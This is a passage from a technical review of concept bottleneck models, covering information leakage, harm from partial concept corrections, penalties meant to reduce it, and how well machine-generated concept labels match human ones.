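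*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage without estimating entropies. It ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the task label, then trains two linear classifiers to predict that label from the first few concepts, one using their true labels and the other using their predicted values. The true labels of nearly irrelevant concepts should predict little, so if the classifier using predicted values does better, that suggests leakage. Linear classifiers will miss leaked information that is encoded nonlinearly.

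All measures based on concept values also fail to detect when a model bypasses those values entirely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a label leakage score of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and only 0.002 for an energy-based one, a design that scores how well concepts and labels fit together. The energy-based model's score is low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the label depends on the concept values.

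### Predicting a concept is not containing only that concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that leakage follows from the training objective itself. Concept supervision requires that a concept $c_j$ can be predicted from its internal value $z_j$. Nothing in the objective requires $z_j$ to exclude other information. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. The objective makes $z_j$ sufficient for the concept, but a true bottleneck also needs it to be minimal:

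$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$$

Under this condition, the image $X$ gives no further information about the internal value once the true concept is known. The coin example violates the condition by one bit, because even when the concept is known to be present, the value can be 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the image.

The proposed remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, penalises information beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the encoder's value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the coin example, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to internal scores of about 2.2 and 0.8. The penalty pulls both scores towards 3, which shrinks the difference between them. During training, the encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, which makes small remaining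 differences hard for the label predictor to use.

The fixed targets also simplify corrections, because a user can mark a concept as present by entering 3, without a percentile rule.

A weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\gamma$ grows, the model loses any information about the label that the concept list lacks, so its predictions may not improve. The argument implies that some of the accuracy of ordinary bottleneck models comes from information that users cannot see.

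### Deliberate bypasses

Some designs give the missing information its own path to the label. In general, the label predictor receives the concept values and a second, unlabelled description of the image, $\psi(x)$:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$$

In one hybrid design, $\psi(x)$ is a set of extra units beside the concept units. Designers hope that these will encode whatever the concept list omits, so that the labelled units encode only their own concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled unit in the three-concept example. The labelled units still predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of almost 0.7, and the new unit did not represent it consistently across training runs.

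A residual connection adds a correction to the label score, computed directly from the network's activations. The hybrid model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues uses one, and it recovered most of the accuracy their bottleneck lost on CIFAR-100.

Concept embedding models carry their extra information in the "present" and "absent" vectors that they mix for each concept, rather than in a separate path. They compute both vectors from the image. In the coin example, the "present" vector could be (1, 1) for images with label 1 and (1, 0) for the others. A user who corrects the concept by setting its probability to 1 selects the "present" vector, but the label can still be read from its second number. If the model represented the concept with a single number, the correction would overwrite the leaked information. Parisini and colleagues therefore warn that good results after corrections do not show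 that these models are free of leakage.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck* tests the effect of this freedom by comparing several designs on deliberately incomplete concept lists. For the birds, the researchers gave the models 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes and hid the other 15. MPI3D is a set of images with every factor known, such as colour and position, and the label is the object's shape. In the table, "extra" is the share of uncertainty about hidden, label-related attributes that a model's internal values remove, beyond what the true concepts explain. The autoregressive model passes only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor.

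| Model | Extra, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Extra, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Extra, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
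| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the concepts contain little information about the shape, so letting other information through raises accuracy by about 75 percentage points. On photographs, the concept embedding model beats the autoregressive one by far less, about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on the birds. It does no better than the ordinary bottleneck, which already leaks enough information to match a network without concepts. On the birds, the ordinary bottleneck holds as much extra information as that network does. Some researchers consider part of this leakage useful, but whether it is depends on how models behave after corrections.

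### What it costs to close the paths

The simplest remedy is to round every concept prediction to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. In the coin example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the leaked bit. Rounded values can still leak information through their errors, for instance if the encoder misses hooked beaks mainly in terns. A label predictor trained on true concept labels can't learn these error patterns.

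*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable accuracy figures for the birds with the usual concept list. In joint training, rounding lowered species accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. In independent training, it made almost no difference, and accuracy was 64.4% with rounded values and 63.9% with probabilities. This fits the leakage account, because an independently trained label predictor never learned to use the extra information that rounding removes.

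Rounding each concept separately can produce combinations that no real bird has. An autoregressive model reduces this problem by predicting the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts before it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_j p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

If the model has already predicted black wings, it can use that prediction when it predicts the colour of the back. In the experiments of Galliamov and colleagues, this design reached 76.1% on the birds, well above the other rounded models and also above the joint model with probabilities. It makes better use of the listed concepts but cannot supply missing ones, which is why its accuracy on MPI3D is only 24.2%. The 28.2% of extra information in its row is consistent with this because the researchers measured the internal values before the yes-or-no step, so the information is in the encoder but does not reach the label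 predictor.

The minimal model removes the extra information earlier, in the encoder's values. On MPI3D, a weak penalty cut this information from 28.1% to 10.7%, and accuracy fell by only 7 points. Removing the rest lowered accuracy by another 68 points. A model can therefore leak much less than before and still depend on the remaining leakage for most of its accuracy.

The penalty worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strong version lowered the extra information by less than one percentage point from the ordinary bottleneck's 18.5%, while accuracy fell by 3.3 points. On the bird images, it removed about a third of the extra information, and accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Concept accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a user could not have used it to tell which model leaked more. The paper acknowledges that removing all the extra information remains difficult for highly varied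 images.

Galliamov and colleagues use a different information-bottleneck penalty, which limits all information that the concept values carry about the image. Apart from a term that ties the concept layer to the network's internal features, their objective is to maximise

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) - \beta\, I(X; \hat{C})$$

The difference from the minimal model matters because this penalty applies to both legitimate concept information and leakage, while the first term rewards any information about the label. In the coin example, the leaked bit adds 1 through the first term and subtracts only 0.5 through the second when $\beta$ is 0.5, the value used in the experiments. On these two terms alone, keeping the leak would therefore raise the objective by 0.5.

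On the birds, the penalty nevertheless raised the joint model's species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered its oracle impurity score from 4.69 to 2.01. But Parisini and colleagues found this score unreliable, and it may be measuring something other than leakage here. The independently trained model with rounded concepts scored 3.77, higher than the penalised model, although it should have the least leakage of all. Galliamov and colleagues also found that ordinary bottleneck models sometimes held less information about the image than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty should achieve. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. The gain in accuracy may well be real, but it isn't good evidence that the penalty removed leakage.

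Another idea is to remove correlations between the concept values. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a method that does this, and could still predict each concept from the units representing other concepts. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if $a$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with $a^2$ is zero, although $a$ determines $a^2$.

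### How the encoder organises its evidence

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* examines an earlier part of the model, the encoder's filters, each of which searches the whole image for one visual pattern. It proposes that the filters behind a concept should form one coherent group, a property it calls concept integrity. A program sorts the filters into 16 groups by how similarly they respond to images, and two scores then describe the result.

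Group coherence measures whether the filters in a group respond to the same concept. It assigns each group the concept the group responds to most strongly, then divides each filter's correlation with that concept by the filter's highest correlation with any concept. For example, if a filter in the "striped chest" group has a correlation of 0.5 with stripes and its highest correlation is 0.6, with hooked beaks, it contributes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

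Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. If ten filters respond to "hooked beak" and four of them are in that group, the coverage is 0.4. The integrity score is the geometric mean of the two averages:

$$\mathrm{CIS} = \sqrt{\mathrm{GC} \cdot \mathrm{CC}}$$

A model can't reach a high score by doing well on only one of them. To raise the score, the researchers add a training term that rewards similar responses within groups and different responses between groups. The term needs no extra labels.

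| Model, birds | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 90.8% | 65.3% |
| Concept embedding | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 91.5% | 68.8% |
| Bottleneck with integrity term | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 90.6% | 68.7% |

The integrity term raised the bird model's integrity score without reducing species accuracy. On the celebrity faces and Animals with Attributes 2, it raised the score by less and slightly improved label accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. The score depends on the number of groups. For the bird model with the integrity term, it was 0.693 with 8 groups and 0.383 with 64, so scores are comparable only for the same number of groups.

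Integrity does not measure leakage. A well-organised group of filters can still produce 0.7 for one label and 0.9 for the other, and the integrity term does not stop the label predictor from using the difference. The work's evidence on leakage is indirect. Models with higher integrity responded more strongly to correct and incorrect concept values, which is consistent with less reliance on other information but does not prove it.

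A test with few concept labels is harder to interpret. With only 10% of the bird concept labels available in training, the ordinary bottleneck's species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 10.4%, while the model with the integrity term fell only from 68.7% to 63.5%. The researchers conclude that coherent filters make better use of scarce labels. But the concept embedding model also kept most of its accuracy, at 59.4%, and its vectors have ample room for information beyond the concepts. Weaker concept supervision leaves more room for leakage in any jointly trained model. High species accuracy with few concept labels could therefore mean that a model learned the concepts efficiently or that it relied on them less.

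## When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Entering the true value of a concept can make the prediction worse, although a user would expect it to help. In Koh's knee model with very weak concept supervision, such corrections slightly increased the error. This can happen if the label predictor adapts to the encoder's typical mistakes. Suppose the encoder returns 0.3 whenever a bone spur is present and 0 otherwise. A label predictor trained on these values can learn a weight of 10 for the concept, so that a spur adds 10 × 0.3 = 3 to the grade. If a radiologist then enters the true value of 1, the spur adds 10 to the grade, although the highest possible grade is 3.

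### Measuring the harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call this failure intervention harm. For a set $S$ of concepts, they compare the average label error after correcting those concepts in every test image, $R_S$, with the average error without corrections, $R_\varnothing$:

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

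Correcting a set $S$ of concepts is harmful if $\eta(S)$ is positive. If the model has a bypass, its value stays the same during the correction. Endpoint harm is harm after correcting every concept, and partial harm is harm after correcting only some of them.

Because $\eta(S)$ is an average, it can be negative even when the correction makes some predictions worse. Some of these worse predictions are unavoidable, since true evidence can mislead. For example, a striped chest may point to a common striped species when the bird in the picture belongs to a rare one. But if a predictor used all its evidence perfectly, corrections would never raise its average log error (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label), because extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average. A clearly positive $\eta(S)$ is therefore a sign that the model handles the corrected values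 badly.

Correcting only some of a model's concept values can make its prediction worse, even when correcting all of them would not. Suppose a model classifies a brain tumour as progressing if its volume has grown by at least 40% between two scans. The true volumes are 20 and 22 cm³, a growth of 10%. The encoder underestimates them as 10 and 12 cm³, a growth of 20%, so the model still correctly predicts "not progressing". If a doctor corrects only the second volume, the calculated growth becomes 120% and the model wrongly predicts progression. Correcting the first volume too restores the right answer.

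### An input that training never showed

A bypass can also cause a true correction to make the prediction worse. Suppose a label predictor must distinguish species A from species B using one concept value $c$ and one bypass value $z$. The training images produce only three combinations of these values, and two different rules fit them perfectly.

| $c$ | $z$ | Species in training | Rule: A if exactly one is 1 | Rule: A if at least one is 1 |
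|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | A | A |
| 0 | 1 | A | A | A |
| 0 | 0 | B | B | B |
| 1 | 1 | Never occurs | B | A |

A new image of species A produces (0, 1), although the concept $c$ is present. Both rules still give the right answer. The user notices that the concept value is wrong and sets $c$ to 1, so the predictor receives (1, 1). A model that learned the "exactly one" rule switches from A to B, while one that learned the "at least one" rule still answers A. Both models had the same accuracy on the training images, so no one could have detected the difference from that accuracy.

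### The case for keeping some leakage

Removing the bypass would prevent this failure, but it would also remove information the model may need. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper that Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that this loss is too great. Most concept lists are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. Few people would accept the resulting loss of accuracy to get a model that is easier to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that designers should allow some leakage and control it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation.

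Sufficiency means that the bypass $Z$ supplies everything about the label $Y$ that the image $X$ contains and the true concepts $C$ lack:

$$I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

For example, if the listed concepts narrow a bird down to two species that differ only in the tail, the bypass has to represent the tail to tell them apart.

Localisation means that information about a concept sits in the value that a user can overwrite. For a model with a separate bypass, it requires

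$$I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid Z, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $C_{-i}$ stands for all concepts except $i$. The left side is what the value of concept $i$ adds to everything else the predictor receives. The right side is what the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the bypass also encoded the shape of the beak, the beak value would add nothing to it, and the left side would fall to zero. A user who overwrote the beak value would then leave a second copy in place.

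To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the label error after a full correction to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(c, z),\, y)\big]$$

Suppose that corrections change only the concept values and that the predictor is flexible enough to learn the right probabilities. The lowest log error it can then reach is

$$H(Y \mid C, Z) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; Z \mid C)$$

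The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the error only by raising the second term, which is the quantity sufficiency concerns. Localisation has no such objective, but Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that it follows anyway because networks tend to learn simple solutions. When the true concept value always appears in the same place, using it there is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

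His main experiments use 22 bird concepts and a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units. When a simulated user corrected its concepts, the hybrid became more accurate only if it had been trained with the full-correction loss. Before any correction, the hybrid trained with this loss named 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about equally well. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for a species matched those of the independent model. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.5, while the hybrid trained without the loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model. This suggests that the loss made the hybrid use its concepts much as the independent model does, but comparing the top five inputs does not show how much the 500 unlabelled units contribute together.

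The loss does not work for every design. On a version of Animals with Attributes 2 with only 9 of the 85 attributes, ordinary joint bottlenecks trained with the loss were more accurate than independent ones before correction, but lost accuracy as corrections began. Each correction overwrote some of the leaked information that the joint bottlenecks relied on.

Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that the two conditions describe only the inputs to the label predictor. Meeting both conditions makes an accurate, correctable model possible, but the predictor can still use its inputs badly.

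### A counterexample to the two conditions

Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that caveat as a theorem. They construct a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds almost exactly, and harm can be arbitrarily large.

Let the concept $C$ and a hidden factor $U$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the label be a number, $Y = C + bU$, where $b$ is large. The encoder gets the concept wrong with a small probability $p$. The bypass does not hold $U$ itself. It holds

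$$Z = \hat{C} \oplus U$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, as in the rule from the species example. Applying the same operation again recovers the hidden factor, since $\hat{C} \oplus Z = U$. The predictor therefore returns $\hat{C} + b(\hat{C} \oplus Z)$, and its only error comes from the concept. The squared error is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise zero, so it averages $p$.

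Suppose a user corrects a wrong concept value. The bypass still holds the number computed from the old value, so the operation returns $1 - U$ instead of $U$. The concept part of the answer is now right, but the hidden part is wrong by $b$. The average squared error becomes $b^2 p$. With $p = 0.01$ and $b = 100$, it rises from 0.01 to 100.

Localisation holds because the concept value adds 1 bit of information about the label once $Z$ is known, and the true concept also provides 1 bit. Sufficiency falls short only by the entropy of the encoder's errors, which is about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.01. A smaller $p$ shrinks this gap, and a larger $b$ can always offset the smaller $p$, so the two conditions do not limit the harm.

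The theorem is less alarming for classifiers, because the unlimited harm comes from a label that can be an arbitrarily large number. The share of wrong answers is $p$ both before and after the correction, since every prediction that gets worse was already wrong. The harm also depends on the small gap in sufficiency. A bypass that held $U$ itself would close that gap, and correcting the concept would then remove the error entirely. The full-correction loss favours that bypass. So the theorem shows that nearly meeting the conditions gives no guarantee, but not that training for them is useless.

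In this construction, a correction does damage because it changes the concept but not the bypass. Marcou and colleagues' model updates its unlabelled variables after each correction, and on a shortened list of bird concepts its accuracy exceeded 90% once all the concepts had their true values. Such updates can also do harm, as on Animals with Attributes 2, where the first few corrections slightly lowered the overall quality of the model's concept predictions before later ones raised it again.

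### Fifty concepts in 512 orders

Verghese and colleagues first measured how common harm is on synthetic data with five labelled concepts, few enough to test all 120 orders of correction. With ordinary training, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The full-correction loss removed the average harm once all five concepts were corrected, but some partial corrections still did harm. Harmful orders became more common as the label depended more on concepts missing from the labelled set.

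Verghese and colleagues then built 80 lists of 50 bird attributes each and trained hybrid models with 32 unlabelled values on fixed image features from CLIP. They corrected concepts using the labels recorded for each photograph rather than the majority vote for its species. All the lists were far from complete. A simple classifier given the true concepts still had 60% to 86% of its original uncertainty about the species. Fifty concepts allow $2^{50}$ combinations of corrections, too many to test, so they sampled 512 random orders of correction. They counted an order as harmful if the average log error at any intermediate point exceeded the uncorrected error by more than $10^{-8}$.

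With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, the same corrections lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the paths still contained a harmful state. This is probably because the label predictor is trained only on inputs with no corrections or all of them, not on partly corrected inputs.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each harmful step. If $\ell_S$ is the label error on one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, the penalty for correcting one more concept $i$ is

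$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

A step that raises the error from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3 to the penalty, while a step that lowers the error adds nothing. Each training batch samples five steps from anywhere between the first correction and the last. The penalty is used to adjust the bypass and the label predictor but not the concept estimates, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making those estimates less accurate.

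Adding this penalty to the full-correction loss cut the share of harmful paths from 91.2% to 51.4%. The largest harm on the sampled paths fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Species accuracy before correction was about 78% with all three kinds of training.

Even the larger of these harms is small. An increase of 0.0054 in log error is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. The path counts are high partly because the threshold is so low, at $10^{-8}$, that almost any increase counts.

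### Less harm, but not better predictions

The step penalty depends on the difference between two errors, so a model can reduce it without improving any corrected prediction. The model can start from a worse prediction, so that a correction has less room to make it worse, or it can respond less to every correction. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bird experiment to check for both. The table shows what changed when the step penalty was added to the full-correction loss. The models' confidence was adjusted on separate images before these figures were measured.

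| Change from adding the penalty | Verghese and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful paths | −39.9 points | −39.5 points |
| Largest harm on sampled paths | −0.0050 | −0.0039 |
| Accuracy before correction | −0.10 points | −0.06 points |
| Log error before correction | Not reported | +0.0049 |
| Log error after partial correction | Not reported | +0.0047 |
| Log error after full correction | Not reported | +0.0054 |

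Harm did fall, but the log error rose at every stage for all 80 concept lists. Most of the apparent improvement came from the worse starting point.

Lai and colleagues then held the uncorrected predictions fixed, so the penalty could change only how the model responded to corrections. For the first correction on each path, the penalised model kept 8.5% of the harm but only 9.3% of the benefit. When the uncorrected predictions were not held fixed, the researchers could match the penalised model's largest partial harm by taking an unpenalised model and multiplying the effect of every correction by a constant, typically about 0.13. This weakened model also had a lower log error before, during and after correction. However, 61% of its paths were harmful, compared with 45% for the penalised model, so the penalty did more than weaken the corrections.

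A likely cause is that the penalty applies to individual images. As in the striped bird example, a true concept can lower the probability of the right species on one image and still help on average. In models trained without the penalty, steps that reduced the average error accounted for about 40% of the total increase in error that the penalty would have counted. Penalising those steps discourages the model from using good evidence.

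The strength of the penalty also matters. Verghese and colleagues weighted it 100 times as heavily as the ordinary label error. At a weight of 3, Lai and colleagues obtained 28% of the reduction in harm without increasing the error after partial corrections. When they trained on the label error at partly corrected states instead, the error after partial corrections fell, but the measured harm did not. That may be the better result for someone who wants accurate answers after a few corrections.

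Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern in breast ultrasound when they compared training on the average correction with training on the worst one. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, the worst-case models did less harm in all 21 comparisons, but benefit fell by more than harm did. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073. These models predicted the concepts poorly, and one comparison reversed when both models started from the other's predictions, so the result is more useful for deciding how to measure harm than for choosing which model a hospital should use.

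### Consistency training for brain tumours

*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the mismatch between estimated and true values. Its model compares two MRI scans of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, and sorts the response to treatment into four categories. It estimates the tumour's size on both dates, then uses fixed rules, including the 40% threshold from the earlier example, to compute the percentage changes. A trained label predictor combines the results.

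During training, the program randomly replaces size estimates with their true values, each with a probability that rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the first 15 passes through the data. It recomputes the percentage changes and obtains a second prediction, $\tilde{y}$. The training objective then penalises the difference from the original prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$L_{\text{IC}} = D(\hat{y} \,\|\, \tilde{y})$$

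$D$ is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Unlike the step penalty, this term penalises every change in the prediction, including improvements. If training reduced it to zero, corrections like those used in training would no longer affect the answer. The term therefore protects the prediction from unfamiliar inputs but may make corrections less useful.

Tarek and colleagues call consistency training one of the most important parts of the model. Without it, the F1 score, which here weights the four categories equally, fell from 0.696 to 0.354. They tested this on only one of five divisions of the data, the one on which the full model did best. The comparison also measured predictions without corrections, so it does not show whether the training made corrections safer.

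Their correction experiments suggest that corrections could still make predictions worse. Across all five divisions of the data, the F1 score without corrections was 0.477. With one to eight corrections, it averaged 0.576 when the most useful concepts were corrected first, but only 0.392 when the concepts were random. The useful order came from results on the same division, so a doctor would not know it in advance. In a separate analysis, two random corrections lowered the score from 0.481 to 0.437, while corrections in the supposedly useful order did not raise it. Tarek and colleagues attribute the losses to partial corrections that make linked measurements inconsistent, as when the doctor in the example corrected only one of the two volumes.

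### Correcting two concepts out of fifty

In the bird experiment, 51.4% of paths were harmful, meaning that the average error was too high at one or more intermediate points. Someone who stops after two corrections reaches only the first two points, so the share of orders that are harmful on average by then may be lower than 51.4% but cannot be higher. The average harm is also likely to be tiny, since even the largest harm on the sampled paths averaged 0.0004.

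The user has much less assurance about a single photograph, because large improvements on some images and large losses on others can average out to a small change, and she can't tell from the new prediction which kind of image she has. The experiment also corrected the same randomly chosen concepts in every image, whether or not the encoder had made a mistake. A real user would choose concepts that look wrong in her picture. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that random orders may not represent how people choose, and the brain-tumour results suggest that the choice can matter a great deal.

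Fifty concepts form only 1,225 pairs, so developers can have a program correct each pair on every test image and record how often the prediction improves or gets worse, and by how much. The results can also show which concepts are safe to correct only as a pair, so that the interface can require both tumour volumes before it recomputes the answer.

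## Whether a concept value means what its name says

Concept supervision trains each unit in the concept layer to match its labels on the training images, but it does not control what the encoder uses to match them. The "striped chest" unit could match its labels by detecting stripes, by detecting something that usually accompanies stripes, or by recognising the species. A user who corrects its value may therefore be wrong to assume that the old value was the model's estimate of whether the chest is striped. The unit's meaning also depends on who or what supplied the labels.

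### One symptom that predicts almost the whole grade

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. For comparison, they trained a predictor to estimate the grade from the true values of that concept. Using only the tenth concept, this predictor had a grade error of 0.80, and an independently trained bottleneck had 0.79. A jointly trained bottleneck had an error of 0.44, barely worse than the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. The pattern was the same for the other nine concepts, with joint errors between 0.45 and 0.50.

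This is leakage, and here it is large enough to make the unit's name misleading, because a value that predicts the grade so well is closer to an estimate of the grade than of one symptom. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods to produce concepts that people can interpret and correct as intended.

### Which parts of the picture affect a concept

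The same team then asked where in the picture the bird concepts come from. They used saliency maps, which give every pixel a score for its effect on an output. Their main method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, in this case random noise, and changes it gradually into the real image $x$. For a concept unit $g_j$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

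The scores add up to the total change in the unit's value. Suppose a "striped chest" unit computes 3 times a chest pixel plus 2 times a head pixel, and both pixels rise from 0 to 1. The chest pixel then scores 3 and the head pixel 2, so 40% of the "striped chest" value comes from the head.

Margeloiu and colleagues made these saliency maps for training photographs in which both a joint and an independent model had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. The independent model's encoder is trained without species labels, so joint training cannot be the only cause of these mismatches. *Semi-Supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports that concept predictions often correspond to irrelevant features of the input.

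The maps give reason for suspicion but are not proof. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to bottleneck models, and they show example pictures without counting how often the problem occurs. Their overall map for "wing pattern" averages the maps for solid, spotted and striped wings, which could spread the highlighted area. A sound wing detector might also need the rest of the bird to locate the wing. These explanations fit less well with the maps for "leg color", which did not highlight the leg. A more direct test would be to recolour the legs in a photograph and check whether the unit responds, but they did not try this.

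### How a wrong detector passes the test

A detector can respond to the wrong thing and still score well, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidences. Suppose that striped chests and hooked beaks usually occur together, and that a "striped chest" unit has learned to detect only hooked beaks. On 1,000 invented test images, it would do as follows:

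| Bird in the picture | Images | Unit's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and hooked beak | 475 | Striped | Yes |
| Neither | 475 | Not striped | Yes |
| Stripes only | 25 | Not striped | No |
| Hooked beak only | 25 | Striped | No |

The unit's concept accuracy is 95%, although it has never detected a stripe. It is wrong on all 50 images in which one property appears without the other, and only those images can reveal the error.

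How much this harms control depends on how the label predictor was trained. With sequential training, the predictor adapts to what the unit actually detects, so it uses the "striped chest" value as evidence of a hooked beak. If a user sees a bird with a hooked beak and a plain chest and sets the value to 0, the predictor responds as if the beak were not hooked. Deleting the concept for all images would also remove the model's evidence about beaks. An independently trained predictor learns from true labels what stripes imply, so the same correction would have the intended effect.

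### What a network learns from labels assigned by species

In the standard bird data, the species is a cue that never fails, because the majority vote gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. Let $t_j(y)$ be 1 if species $y$ has the label for concept $j$, and 0 otherwise. The concept loss is lowest on average when the encoder returns

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_y t_j(y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

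This formula describes a species classifier followed by a lookup table. Suppose a bird is seen from behind and, judging from the image, there is a 70% chance that it belongs to a species labelled "striped breast" and a 30% chance that it belongs to one labelled "plain". The best value for "striped breast" is then 0.7, although no breast is visible. If the picture clearly shows an unusual, plain-breasted member of the first species, the best value is close to 1, which is wrong for that bird.

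The unit therefore estimates whether the bird belongs to a species that typically has a striped breast. This may be useful, but a user would expect it to estimate whether the bird in the image has one. The labels may also explain the saliency maps. The whole bird helps to identify the species, so a network that has learned these labels well should respond to the whole bird. The maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* are all of birds, so they can't distinguish a fault of bottleneck models from an effect of the labels. The knee concepts would be a better test because radiologists recorded them for each X-ray.

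### Concepts and labels without people

Most image collections have no concept labels, and many recent models get them from other models. Researchers often call these models label-free, although the models still need the final labels. Building one usually takes four steps.

First, a language model such as ChatGPT lists properties that help to identify each class, and a program filters the list. Second, a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, judges how well each concept fits each training image. CLIP does this by turning the image $x$ and the concept's description $t_j$ into two lists of numbers and computing their cosine similarity:

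$$s_j = \frac{E_V(x) \cdot E_T(t_j)}{\lVert E_V(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_T(t_j) \rVert}$$

Third, the concept encoder learns to reproduce these scores. Finally, a linear label predictor is fitted to the encoder's outputs, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts per label small.

One variant, Language in a Bottle (LaBo), skips the third step and uses CLIP's scores directly, so it has to run CLIP on every new image. Another, the vision-language-guided bottleneck, replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever matches a description. This method uses the boxes to discard weak matches. It can also add cropped images of the boxed regions to the training data, which makes the concepts less likely to depend on the background.

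The lists can contain concepts that no photograph could show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* collects examples that survived filtering in published bird models, including "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". CLIP still returns a score for each of them. A unit trained on the scores for "loud, rasping voice" has to encode something visible, perhaps a resemblance to crows, and the user cannot tell from the unit's name what it encodes.

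### How well machine labels agree with the originals

To test the labels separately from the lists, the same study gave every model the concepts that came with each dataset. It used the birds, photographs of celebrities, and Shapes3D, computer-drawn scenes in which each object's colour, shape and size are known exactly. The table shows precision, the share of the machine's answers that the original labels confirm, followed by recall, the share of the original labels that the machine reproduces. Both are averaged over concepts.

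| Labelling model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models did badly on colours and simple shapes, which should be easy. The researchers suspect the drawn scenes differ too much from the models' training images. CLIP's results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used true labels to choose the score above which a concept counted as present.

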